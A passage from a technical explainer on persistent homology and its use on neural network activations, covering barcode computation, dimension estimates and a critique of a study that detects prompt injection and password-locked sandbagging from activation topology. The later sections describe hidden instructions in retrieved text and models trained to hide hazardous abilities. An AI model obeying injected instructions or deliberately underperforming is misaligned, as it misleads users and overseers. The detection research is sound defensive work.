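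At the middle setting used by You and colleagues, a shared edge whose length differs by 1% between models counts as only 0.37 of an edge, and at the strictest setting it counts for practically nothing. Low agreement at these settings is therefore unsurprising for any two separately trained networks. Still, comparing two lists of deaths would miss the agreement they found, because it lies in which points merge.

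### Using H0 to study how a classifier separates its classes

Athreya and Rosen designed *HOLE* to show at which layers, and at which scales, a classifier separates its classes. They mainly study a Vision Transformer with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, which they fine-tuned to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The model reaches 96% accuracy. They ran 200 test images through it, 20 per class, and computed H0 from the cosine distances at each layer. *HOLE* records which images are in each component, so it can compare the components with the true classes at every scale.

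For each layer, the tool picks the scale with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their component. Homogeneity is the share of images that lie in the largest single piece of their class. Many clustering texts call a similar quantity "completeness" and use "homogeneity" for something closer to purity. Suppose A, B and C in the five-point example are one class and D and E another. At ε = 0, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.4. From 2 to just below 5, both are 1. From 5 onwards, purity is 0.6 and homogeneity is 1.

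| Layer | Components | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 197 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 181 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

These averages over three image samples suggest that images become grouped by class abruptly in the last two layers. At layer 11 the combined score is about 0.93, far above the score for 200 isolated images (0.715) or one all-inclusive component (0.37), so the grouping there is real. The early rows show only that no scale matches the classes well. In that case the weights favour isolated images, so the tool reports about 199 components. With equal weights, the all-inclusive component would score 0.55 and the isolated images 0.525, so the same layers might appear as one large component.

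A classifier can still succeed at a layer with low homogeneity. If two classes lie in parallel rows one unit apart, with neighbours in each row two units apart, a straight line between the rows separates the classes perfectly, yet the first merges in H0 all join points from different classes. H0 detects classes separated by wide gaps, a stricter condition than being separable by a line or plane. *HOLE* recommends taking features for other tasks from the shallowest layer with strong class separation, but an earlier layer might work just as well.

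Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis with ten different samples of 200 images. At layer 11, they always found nine or ten components after discarding the small ones, compared with ten true classes. Without that filter, they found 18 to 52, so most components were stray images or tiny groups. The unfiltered number depends heavily on sample size. With the same ten classes, it was 23 for 250 images, 138 for 500 and 464 for 2,000. Athreya and Rosen say the signal levels off at about 200 images, but the ten-sample check they cite for this never changes the sample size. The number can still be informative when sample sizes are equal. With 1,000 images, another fine-tuned version of the same architecture had 37 components, compared with 260 for the first.

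The tool was also sensitive to image damage. With severe random noise in the images, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%, the number of components at layer 11 rose from 33 to 128, and homogeneity fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Purity stayed at 0.95, which Athreya and Rosen interpret as classes fragmenting without mixing. That value is weaker evidence against mixing than it appears, because each component contributes at least one correctly matched image, so purity cannot fall below 0.64 with 128 components among 200 images.

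In a further test they stored each of the network's weights in eight bits, a common way to make models smaller. Accuracy fell by two points, while homogeneity fell by 0.10 at layer 10 (to 0.61) and by 0.05 at layer 11 (to 0.80). They conclude that H0 detects changes that barely affect accuracy. That may be right, but the comparison needs more samples. The unmodified network's homogeneity at layer 10 is 0.77 in one of their three-sample averages and 0.71 in another, so sampling alone produces a difference more than half as large as the reported drop at that layer.

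The language experiment used a BERT text model fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organisations. The tokens grouped by type in the last layer but hardly at all in layer 4. The evidence is visual and covers at most 75 tokens per layer.

### Estimating dimension from the deaths

Steele's formula can also be used to estimate the dimension d. If the total length of the tree grows as n^((d−1)/d), its logarithm plotted against log n is a line with slope s = (d − 1)/d, so d = 1/(1 − s). The analyst computes the tree for random subsamples of several sizes and fits the slope. For example, if the total length grows from 100 to 141 as n goes from 500 to 1,000, the slope is about 0.5 and the estimated dimension is about 2. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* uses the link between H0 and spanning trees to estimate the dimension of texts, in order to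 distinguish machine writing from human writing.

The estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in the slope as d increases. A slope of 0.95 gives a dimension of 20, but 0.94 gives 16.7 and 0.96 gives 25. An error of 0.01 in the slope is easy to make with a few hundred points.

More common estimators use nearest-neighbour distances directly. TwoNN divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of that average as the dimension. Many studies have applied such estimators layer by layer and found that the dimension rises in early layers and falls in later ones, which some interpret as the network forming abstractions.

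Schulte and Rügamer dispute this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Almost every kind of network layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, although standard self-attention satisfies this only for bounded inputs. A Lipschitz map can lower a shape's dimension but not raise it, so the true dimension can never increase from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates increased in the image classifiers they examined and in three language models (Llama, Mistral and Pythia) given 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text. They conclude that the estimators don't track the true dimension even in relative terms. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer because the possible prompts form a countable set, and so do their activations.

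Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to early layers, where the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards one. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the TwoNN formula gives 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises the result to 20.5. The estimates also closely followed an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimators actually measure this spread.

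A layer can raise an estimate of dimension while the true dimension stays the same. If 500 points are scattered over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, neighbours are about 0.002 apart along the strip, twice its width. Any estimator based on neighbours therefore gives a value near one, although the true dimension is two. If a layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about two. Estimates of this kind roughly count the directions in which the cloud is wide compared with the gaps between its points.

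Schulte and Rügamer tested only nearest-neighbour estimators, but the strip would mislead spanning-tree estimates in the same way, since most of the tree's edges are nearest-neighbour distances. Their theorem provides a test, because an estimate that rises from one layer to the next cannot be following the true dimension.

Dimension estimates can also depend on sample size. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which studies networks that model quantum fields on a grid, abandoned TwoNN because the estimates kept changing with the subsample size. It instead reports a related estimator, applied after projecting the data onto five principal components, so the projected data can have at most five dimensions. A report of dimension should therefore give the estimates at several sample sizes and describe any projection. It is safer to call the result an effective dimension at the scale of the sample.

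## Computing the one-dimensional barcode and reading its births and deaths

The merging procedure for H0 skips every edge whose two ends already share a component. In a cloud of 250 points, it uses 249 of the 31,125 edges. Each of the other 30,876 closes a loop when it enters the complex, and the H1 barcode records how long these loops last. Almost all of them fill at the same scale they appear. To find the exceptions, a program has to use a matrix of zeros and ones to work out which triangles fill which loops.

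### Loops as sums of edges

We write a set of edges as a sum, such as AB + BC, and add sums modulo 2, so an edge that occurs in both cancels. The boundary of an edge is the sum of its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is the sum of its three edges. A sum of edges forms a loop (or several) if all the endpoints cancel. Triangles fill a loop if their boundaries add up to it. For example, if the triangles ABC and ACD are in the complex, their shared edge AC cancels, and their boundaries add up to AB + BC + CD + AD, the outline of the area they cover.

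The boundary matrix has one column for each simplex, with a 1 in the row of each face in its boundary. Rows and columns follow the order in which the simplices enter the filtration. An edge enters at its length and a triangle at the length of its longest edge. When several simplices enter at the same scale, points come before edges and edges before triangles, and any fixed rule can break the remaining ties.

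The program then reduces the columns from left to right. In each column it finds the lowest 1, called the pivot, which marks the face that entered last. If an earlier column has its pivot in the same row, the program adds that column to the current one modulo 2, which cancels the pivot. It repeats this with the new lowest 1 until the column is empty or no earlier column shares its pivot.

- If an edge's column ends up empty, the edge has closed a loop. Otherwise, it has merged two components.
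- If a triangle's column keeps a pivot, the triangle fills the loop that the pivot edge closed. The H1 bar runs from the length of that edge to the scale of the triangle.

The additions are necessary because a triangle can fill a loop that is older than the triangle's outline. Each addition replaces the outline with an equivalent loop whose last edge entered earlier. The two loops differ only by patches that triangles have already filled. When no more additions are possible, the last edge of the remaining loop gives the birth. In *Ripser*, Bauer (2019) credits this matrix version to Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Morozov, who rephrased the original persistent homology algorithm in 2006.

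### The unit square in full

As an example, the points A(0, 0), B(1, 0), C(1, 1) and D(0, 1) are the corners of a unit square. The four sides enter the filtration at 1 and the two diagonals at √2, about 1.414. Every triangle contains a diagonal, so all four triangles also enter at 1.414. In the table, the last term of each sum is the pivot.

| Simplex | Scale | Boundary | Columns added | Result | Meaning |
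|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | A + B | none | A + B | a component dies |
| BC | 1 | B + C | none | B + C | a component dies |
| CD | 1 | C + D | none | C + D | a component dies |
| AD | 1 | A + D | CD, BC, AB | empty | a loop is born |
| AC | 1.414 | A + C | BC, AB | empty | a loop is born |
| BD | 1.414 | B + D | CD, BC | empty | a loop is born |
| ABC | 1.414 | AB + BC + AC | none | AB + BC + AC | fills the loop AC closed |
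| ACD | 1.414 | CD + AD + AC | ABC | AB + BC + CD + AD | fills the loop AD closed |
| ABD | 1.414 | AB + AD + BD | none | AB + AD + BD | fills the loop BD closed |
| BCD | 1.414 | BC + CD + BD | ABD, ACD | empty | a void is born |

The H0 barcode has three deaths at 1 and one infinite bar, which belongs to A. The three triangles that keep a pivot give three H1 pairs. Two of them, AC with ABC and BD with ABD, begin and end at 1.414, so the program discards them. The third, AD with ACD, gives the only H1 bar, from 1 to 1.414. The void is the space that the four triangles enclose. The solid tetrahedron fills it at the same scale, and the void does not affect H1.

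Without the additions, the column for ACD would put the birth at 1.414, because the triangle's outline contains the diagonal AC. Adding the column for ABC cancels the diagonal and leaves the outline of the square, which was already complete at 1. Many programs can return this sum of edges as a representative of the loop. With a different rule for ties, another side might close the loop and another triangle might fill it, but the bar would be the same.

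*Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* (2021) gives a simple check for examples this small. It proves that four points can have at most one H1 bar, which begins at the length of the quadrilateral's longest side and ends at the length of its shorter diagonal, provided that the diagonal is longer than that side. Bauer's worked example, a 3 by 4 rectangle, has a bar from 4 to 5. A 1 by 3 rectangle has a bar from 3 to 3.16, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise.

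### Evenly spaced rings

For n points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, two points j steps apart are at distance 2 sin(πj/n). The loop closes when neighbours join, so

birth = 2 sin(π/n).

The loop fills when a triangle reaches all the way round the centre. The three sides of such a triangle together span n steps, so its longest side spans at least n/3 steps. Therefore

death = 2 sin(πk/n), where k is n/3 rounded up to a whole number.

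| n | Birth | Death | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 | 2.000 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.732 | 0.732 |
| 7 | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.082 |
| 12 | 0.518 | 1.732 | 1.214 |
| 25 | 0.251 | 1.810 | 1.559 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 1.753 | 1.690 |
| dense circle | tends to 0 | tends to 1.732 | tends to 1.732 |

The row for seven points is the ring of weekdays from the discussion of prompts. The death depends on the remainder when n is divided by three. Going from 12 to 13 points on the same circle raises it from 1.732 to 1.870. Small differences in death between sparsely sampled rings may therefore be unrelated to the size of the hole.

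The limit for a dense circle follows from a theorem that Adamaszek and Adams proved in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (2015). The complex keeps the topology of a circle until the scale reaches one third of the circumference, measured along the arc. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between points that far apart is √3, or about 1.732. *Vietoris-Rips Metric Thickenings of the Circle* (2022) describes the history of the result, which was settled first for evenly spaced points and then for the whole circle.

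Beyond that scale, Adamaszek and Adams found that the complex takes on the topology of a three-dimensional sphere, then a five-dimensional one, and so on, until no holes remain. Finite rings can also produce spurious voids. When the scale reaches 1.732 in a regular hexagon, each point is connected to all the others except the one opposite, and the triangles form a hollow octahedron. This produces a two-dimensional bar from 1.732 to 2, even though a hexagon encloses no void. Some bars in higher dimensions can therefore come from a plain ring.

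Such complete results are rare. According to *Vietoris–Rips complexes of ellipses at larger scales* (2025), the circle is the only closed, smooth shape with any holes whose Vietoris–Rips complexes mathematicians understand at every scale, as far as its authors know. For other shapes, the practical way to learn what barcode to expect is to sample points from the shape and compute their barcode.

### What a birth and a death measure

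Every closed route round a hole has a longest step, and the loop's birth is the smallest length that this longest step can have. As with the missing weekday, dropping one of the 12 points in the table delays the birth, from 0.518 to 1, but leaves the death unchanged at 1.732.

The death measures the width of the hole. For a densely sampled round ring it is about 87% of the diameter, but the loop in a flattened ring dies much earlier. If a circle of radius 1 is squashed to half its height, the loop dies at about 1, its short diameter. At that scale, edges straight across the middle join the two long sides, and thin triangles fill the strip between them. A circle squashed to a tenth of its height is still 2 wide, but its loop dies at about 0.2. If neighbouring points on this flatter ring are 0.3 apart, there is no H1 bar.

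Flattening matters for activations because a model may represent a circle's two axes with different strengths, which turns the circle into an ellipse. An ellipse half as tall as it is wide has a quarter as much variance along its short axis as along its long one. Standardising coordinates or projecting onto principal components can change this ratio, and therefore the scale at which the loop dies, without adding or removing points.

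Sampling also affects the death. The loop of a unit square dies at 1.414 when only the four corners are sampled, but at about 1 when many points along the sides are sampled, because points on opposite sides can then connect directly. A sparse sample can make a hole look wider than it is.

Virk (2017) proved in *1-Dimensional Intrinsic Persistence of Geodesic Spaces* that a loop dies at one third of its length when distances are measured along the shape instead of straight across it. The ellipse of half height has a circumference of about 4.84, so its loop would die at about 1.61 instead of 1. For a network of curves, *Geometric Approaches on Persistent Homology* (2021) uses a similar theorem to give the whole H1 barcode. Every bar starts at 0 and ends at a third of the length of one loop, with the loops chosen to be as short as possible. Distances through a nearest-neighbour graph approximate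 distances along the shape, so they make flattened loops easier to detect, provided the graph has no shortcuts across the hole.

### Why H1 births follow H0 deaths

Each edge either joins two components or closes a loop, so the H0 deaths and H1 births come from the same list of distances. In an unevenly spaced ring of n points whose hole is wider than any gap between neighbours, the n − 1 smallest gaps are the H0 deaths and the largest gap is the H1 birth. If the points are evenly spaced, all these values are equal.

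In a general cloud, an edge that closes a loop is at least as long as every spanning-tree edge on the path between its two ends. A loop therefore cannot form before the points around it have connected. If the points spread out, the H0 deaths and H1 births both occur at larger scales.

When Fay and colleagues compared clean and poisoned prompts, they found strong correlations between H0 and H1 statistics. Before training a classifier, they removed any statistic that had a correlation above 0.5 with one they had already kept. The mean H0 death came first in a large block of correlated statistics, so they kept it and it represented the rest. They warn that its prominence in their results doesn't mean that loops are unimportant.

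Births and deaths can move together closely, as in their results for the last layer of Mistral 7B. Poisoned prompts had a mean H1 birth 14.7 higher than clean prompts and a mean H1 death 15.1 higher, but the mean persistence differed by only 0.3. In the last layer of their password-locked Mistral model, supplying the password raised the mean birth by 14.6 and the mean death by 15.3. In both cases, most of the change is a shift of the bars to larger scales. Greater spacing between the points would produce this shift, so a later H1 birth does not independently confirm a later H0 death.

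### What many short bars can carry

Points sampled from a shape without lasting loops usually still give many short H1 bars, which come from small gaps between neighbouring points. In one of Bauer's benchmarks, 192 random points on a sphere gave 53 H1 bars of positive length, although any loop on a sphere can shrink to a point. Where points are dense, the gaps are smaller and the loops around them are born and die earlier, so the short bars carry information about density.

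Short bars also reflect other aspects of local geometry. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts the usual interpretation of long bars as global shape with a newer one, in which short bars reveal texture, curvature or fractal dimension. The clearest evidence comes from *Persistent homology detects curvature* (Bubenik, Hull and colleagues, 2019), which sampled points from discs of radius 1 on surfaces of constant curvature, ranging from −2 (saddle-shaped) through 0 (flat) to 2 (like part of a sphere). These discs are all topologically the same, and none has a hole.

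For each curvature, Bubenik and colleagues drew 1,000 points, computed the H0 and H1 barcodes, and averaged numerical summaries of them over 100 repetitions. They trained a regression on 101 known curvatures and tested it on 100 others. The root mean squared error was 0.027 using H0, 0.038 using H1 and 0.017 using both, for curvatures spanning a range of four units.

They then replaced every distance with its rank, so that the shortest became 1, the next 2, and so on. All the discs now had the same set of distances, so the curvature could be inferred only from how those distances were arranged between points. The error using H0 rose to 0.541, while the error using H1 rose only to 0.171. The short loops must therefore carry information about the arrangement of points that the overall distribution of distances does not.

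Bubenik and colleagues explain the effect using Čech complexes, in which three balls can leave a gap between them. For an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the ratio of death to birth is 1.129 at curvature −2, 1.155 on a flat surface and 1.200 at curvature 2. Three points never form a lasting loop in a Vietoris–Rips complex, so the group's estimates from Vietoris–Rips barcodes must rely on H0 and loops of at least four points.

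This experiment supports keeping short bars when comparing clouds, but activations are a harder case. Each averaged summary used 100,000 points in total, the points were sampled uniformly, and only the curvature varied. Two clouds of activations may differ in density, curvature and dimension all at once, so a difference in their short bars shows that the clouds differ locally but not which of these properties is responsible.

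### What the computation costs

Computing an H1 barcode requires triangles, and their number grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so doubling the points multiplies the triangles by about eight.

| Points | Edges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31,125 | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion |
| 62,000 | 1.9 billion | 40 trillion |

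The matrix reduction described above processes one column per triangle, and most of that work is wasted. In the square, the column for BCD needed two additions, more than any other triangle's, but ended up empty and contributed nothing to H1. In large point clouds, nearly all triangle columns end up empty.

Ripser, Bauer's program for Vietoris–Rips barcodes, avoids this by computing cohomology, a dual version of homology that has the same barcode. It gives each edge a column listing the triangles that contain it, and processes the edges from last to first. The pivot of a column is the triangle that entered earliest. Ripser also skips every edge that caused an H0 death, since such an edge can't have closed a loop. Chen and Kerber proposed this kind of skipping, called clearing.

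For the square, clearing removes AB, BC and CD. The earliest triangle containing BD is ABD, the earliest containing AC is ABC, and the earliest containing AD is ACD. All three pivots are different, so the program finds the same three pairs without any additions. For 250 points, it processes 30,876 edge columns instead of 2.6 million triangle columns.

Clearing and cohomology are effective only in combination. Bauer counted the columns that must be reduced to compute barcodes up to dimension two for 192 points. Plain homology requires about 56 million, and clearing lowers this only to 55 million. Cohomology alone requires 1.18 million, but it has been no faster in practice because the columns that end up empty take so much computation to reduce. Using both leaves 1.16 million columns, only one of which ends up empty.

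Ripser also avoids storing the matrix. It keeps the table of distances and a short record of past additions, and recomputes columns from them as needed. Bauer did this to save memory and found that it also saved time, because modern processors do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data from memory.

Another shortcut avoids most of the remaining computation. The program can immediately pair an edge with a triangle if the edge is the last of the triangle's sides to enter and the triangle is the first to contain that edge. Bauer proved that when all distances are different, these immediate pairs are exactly the H1 pairs of zero length. In a benchmark cloud of 2,000 points, only 576 of 1,386,646 pairs had positive length. On a desktop computer, Ripser computed this H1 barcode in 2.4 seconds with 97 megabytes of memory, while Eirene took 95 seconds and used 8 gigabytes.

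A few thousand points per cloud is therefore a practical size for H1. Fay and colleagues computed 640 barcodes per model from subsamples of 4,096 points, covering two conditions at five layers. They used Ripser++, a version of Ripser for graphics processors described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020).

Setting a maximum scale reduces the computation further. By default, Ripser finds the distance from each point to the point farthest from it, and stops at the smallest of these distances. At that scale, one point is connected to every other point, and its triangles fill every remaining loop, so stopping there doesn't remove or shorten any H1 bars.

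A lower threshold makes much larger point clouds possible but cuts off long bars. Bauer processed 50,000 points from a torus, up to dimension two, in 117 seconds by stopping at a scale of 0.15. Loops still open at the threshold have no recorded death, so with a threshold of 1.5, the ring of 12 points gives a bar that starts at 0.518 and never ends. Many analyses discard infinite bars because H0 always has one, but doing so under a low threshold can delete the most important loop in the data. If the H1 barcode contains an infinite bar, the analyst should raise the threshold and rerun the program.

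### Shapes that H1 misses

An open curve has no loop, so if a model arranges prompts along a line or a gentle arc, H1 has no long bar. A horseshoe can produce one, however. An arc covering 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1 has a gap of length 1 between its ends, so its H1 bar runs from 1 to 1.732, the same as for the ring of 12 points with one missing. The barcode therefore does not distinguish an open horseshoe from a closed ring with a gap in the sampling. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look for prompts that would fall in the gap. The bar vanishes when the arc covers 240 degrees or less.

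Filled shapes have no lasting loops either. *On the effectiveness of persistent homology* (2022), which repeats the curvature experiment, notes that discs give many short H1 bars but no persistent ones. The same is true of solid balls in any dimension, and high-dimensional noise can make a real ring look like a solid ball. A hollow sphere also has no lasting H1 bar. Detecting the sphere requires H2, which involves tetrahedra as well as triangles and takes much more computation.

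H1 does not detect branching either. A Y-shaped set of 13 points, with one at the centre and four along each of three arms, neighbours 1 apart and the arms at equal angles, has 12 H0 deaths at 1 and no H1 bars of positive length. Thirteen points in a straight line, also 1 apart, have the same barcodes. If a model arranged animals in a branching tree of species, neither H0 nor H1 would distinguish the tree from a single line. The pairwise distances do distinguish the Y from the line, since the ends of the line are 12 apart and no two points of the Y are more than 7 apart.

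## Summarising births and deaths, and separating shape from scale

Two clouds of activations usually have different numbers of H1 bars, and the bars of one barcode have no obvious pairing with those of the other. Most statistical methods need the same set of variables for every case, so researchers often replace each barcode with a barcode summary, a fixed list of statistics of its births, deaths and persistences. Many of these statistics depend on the cloud's scale as well as its shape, so two summaries may differ only because one cloud is larger.

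### The 41 numbers in a barcode summary

To compare clean and poisoned prompts, Fay and colleagues reduced the H0 and H1 bars of each cloud to 41 numbers. These were seven statistics (mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and the two quartiles) for each of five quantities, plus three more numbers for each dimension.

| Quantity | How many numbers | If every activation doubles |
|---|---|---|
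| H0 deaths | 7 | they double |
| H1 births | 7 | they double |
| H1 deaths | 7 | they double |
| H1 persistences | 7 | they double |
| H1 birth divided by death | 7 | no change |
| Total persistence (sum of bar lengths), H0 and H1 | 2 | they double |
| Number of bars, H0 and H1 | 2 | no change |
| Persistence entropy, H0 and H1 | 2 | no change |

Of the 41 numbers, 30 grow when the point cloud is scaled up, and the other 11 don't. One of the 11, the number of H0 bars, depends only on how many points there are, so it carries no information about shape when all clouds have the same number of points. The ratio of birth to death lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a loop that fills soon after it forms.

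Most of the statistics in the list describe the typical bar. Suppose a barcode for loops has 500 bars of length 1 and one of length 30. The long bar raises the mean persistence only from 1 to 1.06 and leaves the median and quartiles at 1, though the maximum and standard deviation do reveal it. Such a summary is useful for comparing two conditions, but an analyst looking for one particular loop still needs the barcode.

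### Persistence entropy

Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total length of a barcode is divided among its bars. If the bars have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the length of bar i divided by the sum of all the lengths, then

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The five-point cloud from the discussion of H0 has finite bars of length 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, which add up to 9.5.

| Length | Share p | −p ln p |
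|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.237 |
| 1.5 | 0.158 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.338 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.19 |

Four bars of equal length would give the maximum entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal bars that would have the same entropy, here 3.3. If the longest bar were 50 instead of 5, it would make up 92% of the total length and the entropy would fall to 0.37.

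The maximum entropy for N bars is ln N, so entropy also depends on how many bars there are. If the number of bars is halved and their lengths stay just as even, the entropy falls by ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing by ln N corrects for this, and gives 0.86 for the example. Entropy is also poor at detecting a single long loop among many short ones. For the barcode with 500 loops of length 1 and one of length 30, the entropy is 6.08, only 2% below the maximum of 6.22.

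### What happens when activations grow

Multiplying every activation by a positive number c multiplies every distance by c. Edges and triangles then enter the filtration in the same order, but at c times the scale. The matrix reduction produces the same pairs, so each bar runs from c times its old birth to c times its old death. The ratios, the entropy and the number of bars don't change.

The unit square had one H1 bar, from 1 to 1.41. If the square's sides are three times as long, the bar runs from 3 to 4.24, so its persistence rises from 0.41 to 1.24 while the ratio of birth to death stays at 0.71. The number of loops reported is unaffected only if the program keeps every bar or uses a cutoff that scales with the distances between points. A program that discards bars shorter than 0.5 would report one loop in the large square and none in the small one.

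### Six models under attack

Fay and colleagues have made the most extensive use of barcode summaries on language models so far, in an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They examined six models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and LLaMA-3 70B. Many of the numbers that follow are in the appendices of an earlier version, *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

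The prompts came from TaskTracker, a collection of more than 62,000 examples that each combine a user's request with a retrieved text. In the poisoned examples, the retrieved text contains hidden instructions. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. At each of five layers, the group compared 64 barcode summaries per condition, each computed from 4,096 activations.

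The password-locked models were built to study sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities it has. They are versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B fine-tuned on 3,347 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice in training, once with the password and the correct answer ("unlocked") and once with no password and a wrong answer ("locked").

The main results on poisoned prompts concern three statistics:

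| Model | Higher mean H0 death | Fewer loops | Longer-lasting loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | yes | yes, but reversed in the last layer | yes |
| Mistral 7B | yes | yes | yes |
| LLaMA-3 8B | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | yes | yes | yes, but reversed in the last layer |
| Phi-3-medium | yes | yes | yes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | yes | varies by layer | yes |

The loops in poisoned clouds also tended to form at larger scales, and their lengths were less even. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression" because there are fewer features, although the clouds themselves are more spread out.

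A logistic regression, which predicts a condition from a weighted sum of the statistics, separated clean from poisoned summaries, and locked from unlocked ones, without error in all six models. The group computed Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, to find out which statistics the classifier relied on. In Mistral, a low mean H0 death and a large number of loops pushed the prediction towards "clean".

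### Larger clouds or differently shaped ones?

In the last layer of LLaMA-3 8B, poisoning raised the mean H1 birth by 18.34 and the mean H1 death by 18.93, so the mean persistence rose by only 0.59. If poisoning had only enlarged the clean cloud by a factor c, each mean would have risen by c − 1 times its clean value. The ratio of the rise in mean persistence to the rise in mean death would then equal the ratio of mean persistence to mean death in the clean cloud.

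That fraction is 3.1% in the last layer, 3.2% at layer 24 and 2.5% at layer 16. Enlargement alone would explain these three shifts if a typical clean loop lasts for about 3% of its death scale. One experiment in the appendices to the 2025 version gives absolute values for a small clean cloud from layer 16 of Mistral. The median birth was 69.36 and the median death 71.59, a gap of 3.1% of the median death. The match is only suggestive, because the model and the number of points are different. Still, without scale-free figures, the longer-lasting loops don't count as a finding separate from the larger clouds.

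The number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape, because enlarging a cloud can't change it. In LLaMA-3 8B, poisoned clouds had on average 87 fewer loops than clean ones at layer 1, 80 fewer at layer 8, 18 fewer at layer 16 and 80 fewer at layer 24. The poisoned clouds must therefore differ from the clean ones in shape as well as size. The difference in shape may be local, since most bars in such clouds are short, and the curvature experiment showed that short bars respond to local geometry.

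Entropy was also lower in the poisoned clouds at these layers, by 0.02 to 0.17, but this may only reflect their having fewer loops. If the clean clouds at layer 1 had about 570 loops, losing 87 of them would produce the observed drop of 0.17 even if the lifetimes were just as evenly distributed. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the number of loops would show whether evenness also changed.

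The appendices describe barcodes computed from Euclidean distances between activations, and mention no rescaling of the activations for this part of the study. The group did standardise the 41 statistics before training the classifier. This makes statistics with different units comparable, but leaves differences in size between clouds just as visible. Removing scale requires either standardising the activations before computing the barcode or dividing the births and deaths by some measure of the cloud's size.

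This also limits one of Fay and colleagues' arguments for the method, that barcodes, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, are directly comparable across models. The scale-free statistics are comparable, but the other thirty are in units that vary even within a model. In LLaMA-3 8B, poisoning shifted the mean birth by 0.0005 at layer 1 and by 18.34 at layer 32.

### Where the pattern breaks

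The table for the six models covers only prompt injection, and the sandbagging results in the appendices are less uniform. In LLaMA-3 8B, the locked state had later births and fewer loops than the unlocked state at all five layers. This fits the prompt injection pattern if being locked is the counterpart of being poisoned. In Mistral, the births fit the pattern at layers 1 and 8 but reverse from layer 16 onwards. By the last layer, loops form much later when the prompt contains the password, so the births and deaths resemble those of a poisoned cloud even though the model is answering honestly. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of the mean H0 death changes sign between layers in this model. The logistic regression could still be perfect at every layer because they trained a new one for each.

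Even for prompt injection, the appendices contain a small exception that the summary table omits. At layer 8 of LLaMA-3 8B, loops lasted 0.0001 longer in the clean clouds than in the poisoned ones. The difference is trivial, but if the poisoned clouds were simply enlarged versions of the clean ones, their loops would have lasted slightly longer, so here too something besides size has changed.

The group also tested attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition whose entrants tried to evade defences, including one based on activations. The group used another model to help write 100 clean counterparts, then compared the two sets at layer 16 of Mistral.

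| Statistic | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H0 bars | 64 | 50 |
| Median H0 death | 56.07 | 58.85 |
| Mean H0 death | 55.43 | 51.73 |
| Number of H1 bars | 12 | 4 |
| Median H1 birth | 69.36 | 84.92 |
| Median H1 death | 71.59 | 86.20 |

They read this as the same pattern holding up in a harder test. But the attack cloud has about a fifth fewer points, and a smaller sample alone tends to give fewer loops and later deaths. In a cloud with an effective dimension of five, going from 64 points to 50 would raise the typical H0 death by about 5%, enough to account for the whole rise in the median. The mean H0 death, the leading statistic in the main analysis, fell. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack activations that lie very close together, and prefer the median for that reason. The comparison needs clouds of equal size to support either reading.

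Two measurements that don't depend on scale offer some independent support for a change of shape. Both use the difference between each activation and a baseline activation for the same example. The first is the average cosine distance between these differences, which was usually higher for poisoned prompts in deeper layers, although in LLaMA-3 70B it was lower in the middle layers. The second, the local dispersion ratio, is the variance of each point's 30 nearest neighbours outside their leading direction, divided by their variance along it. This ratio was higher for clean prompts in early layers and often higher for poisoned prompts at layer 16. At that layer, poisoned prompts that the model refused had low ratios, while those it obeyed or ignored had high ones.

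The dispersion results have two problems. The group chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, which exaggerates the difference. As a control, they also split a mixed pool of clean and poisoned prompts randomly in half, and found systematic differences between the halves. These differences point to a fault in the sampling, since two random halves of one pool should differ only by chance, but the group takes them as a sign that the ratio captures real geometry.

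### What perfect classification shows

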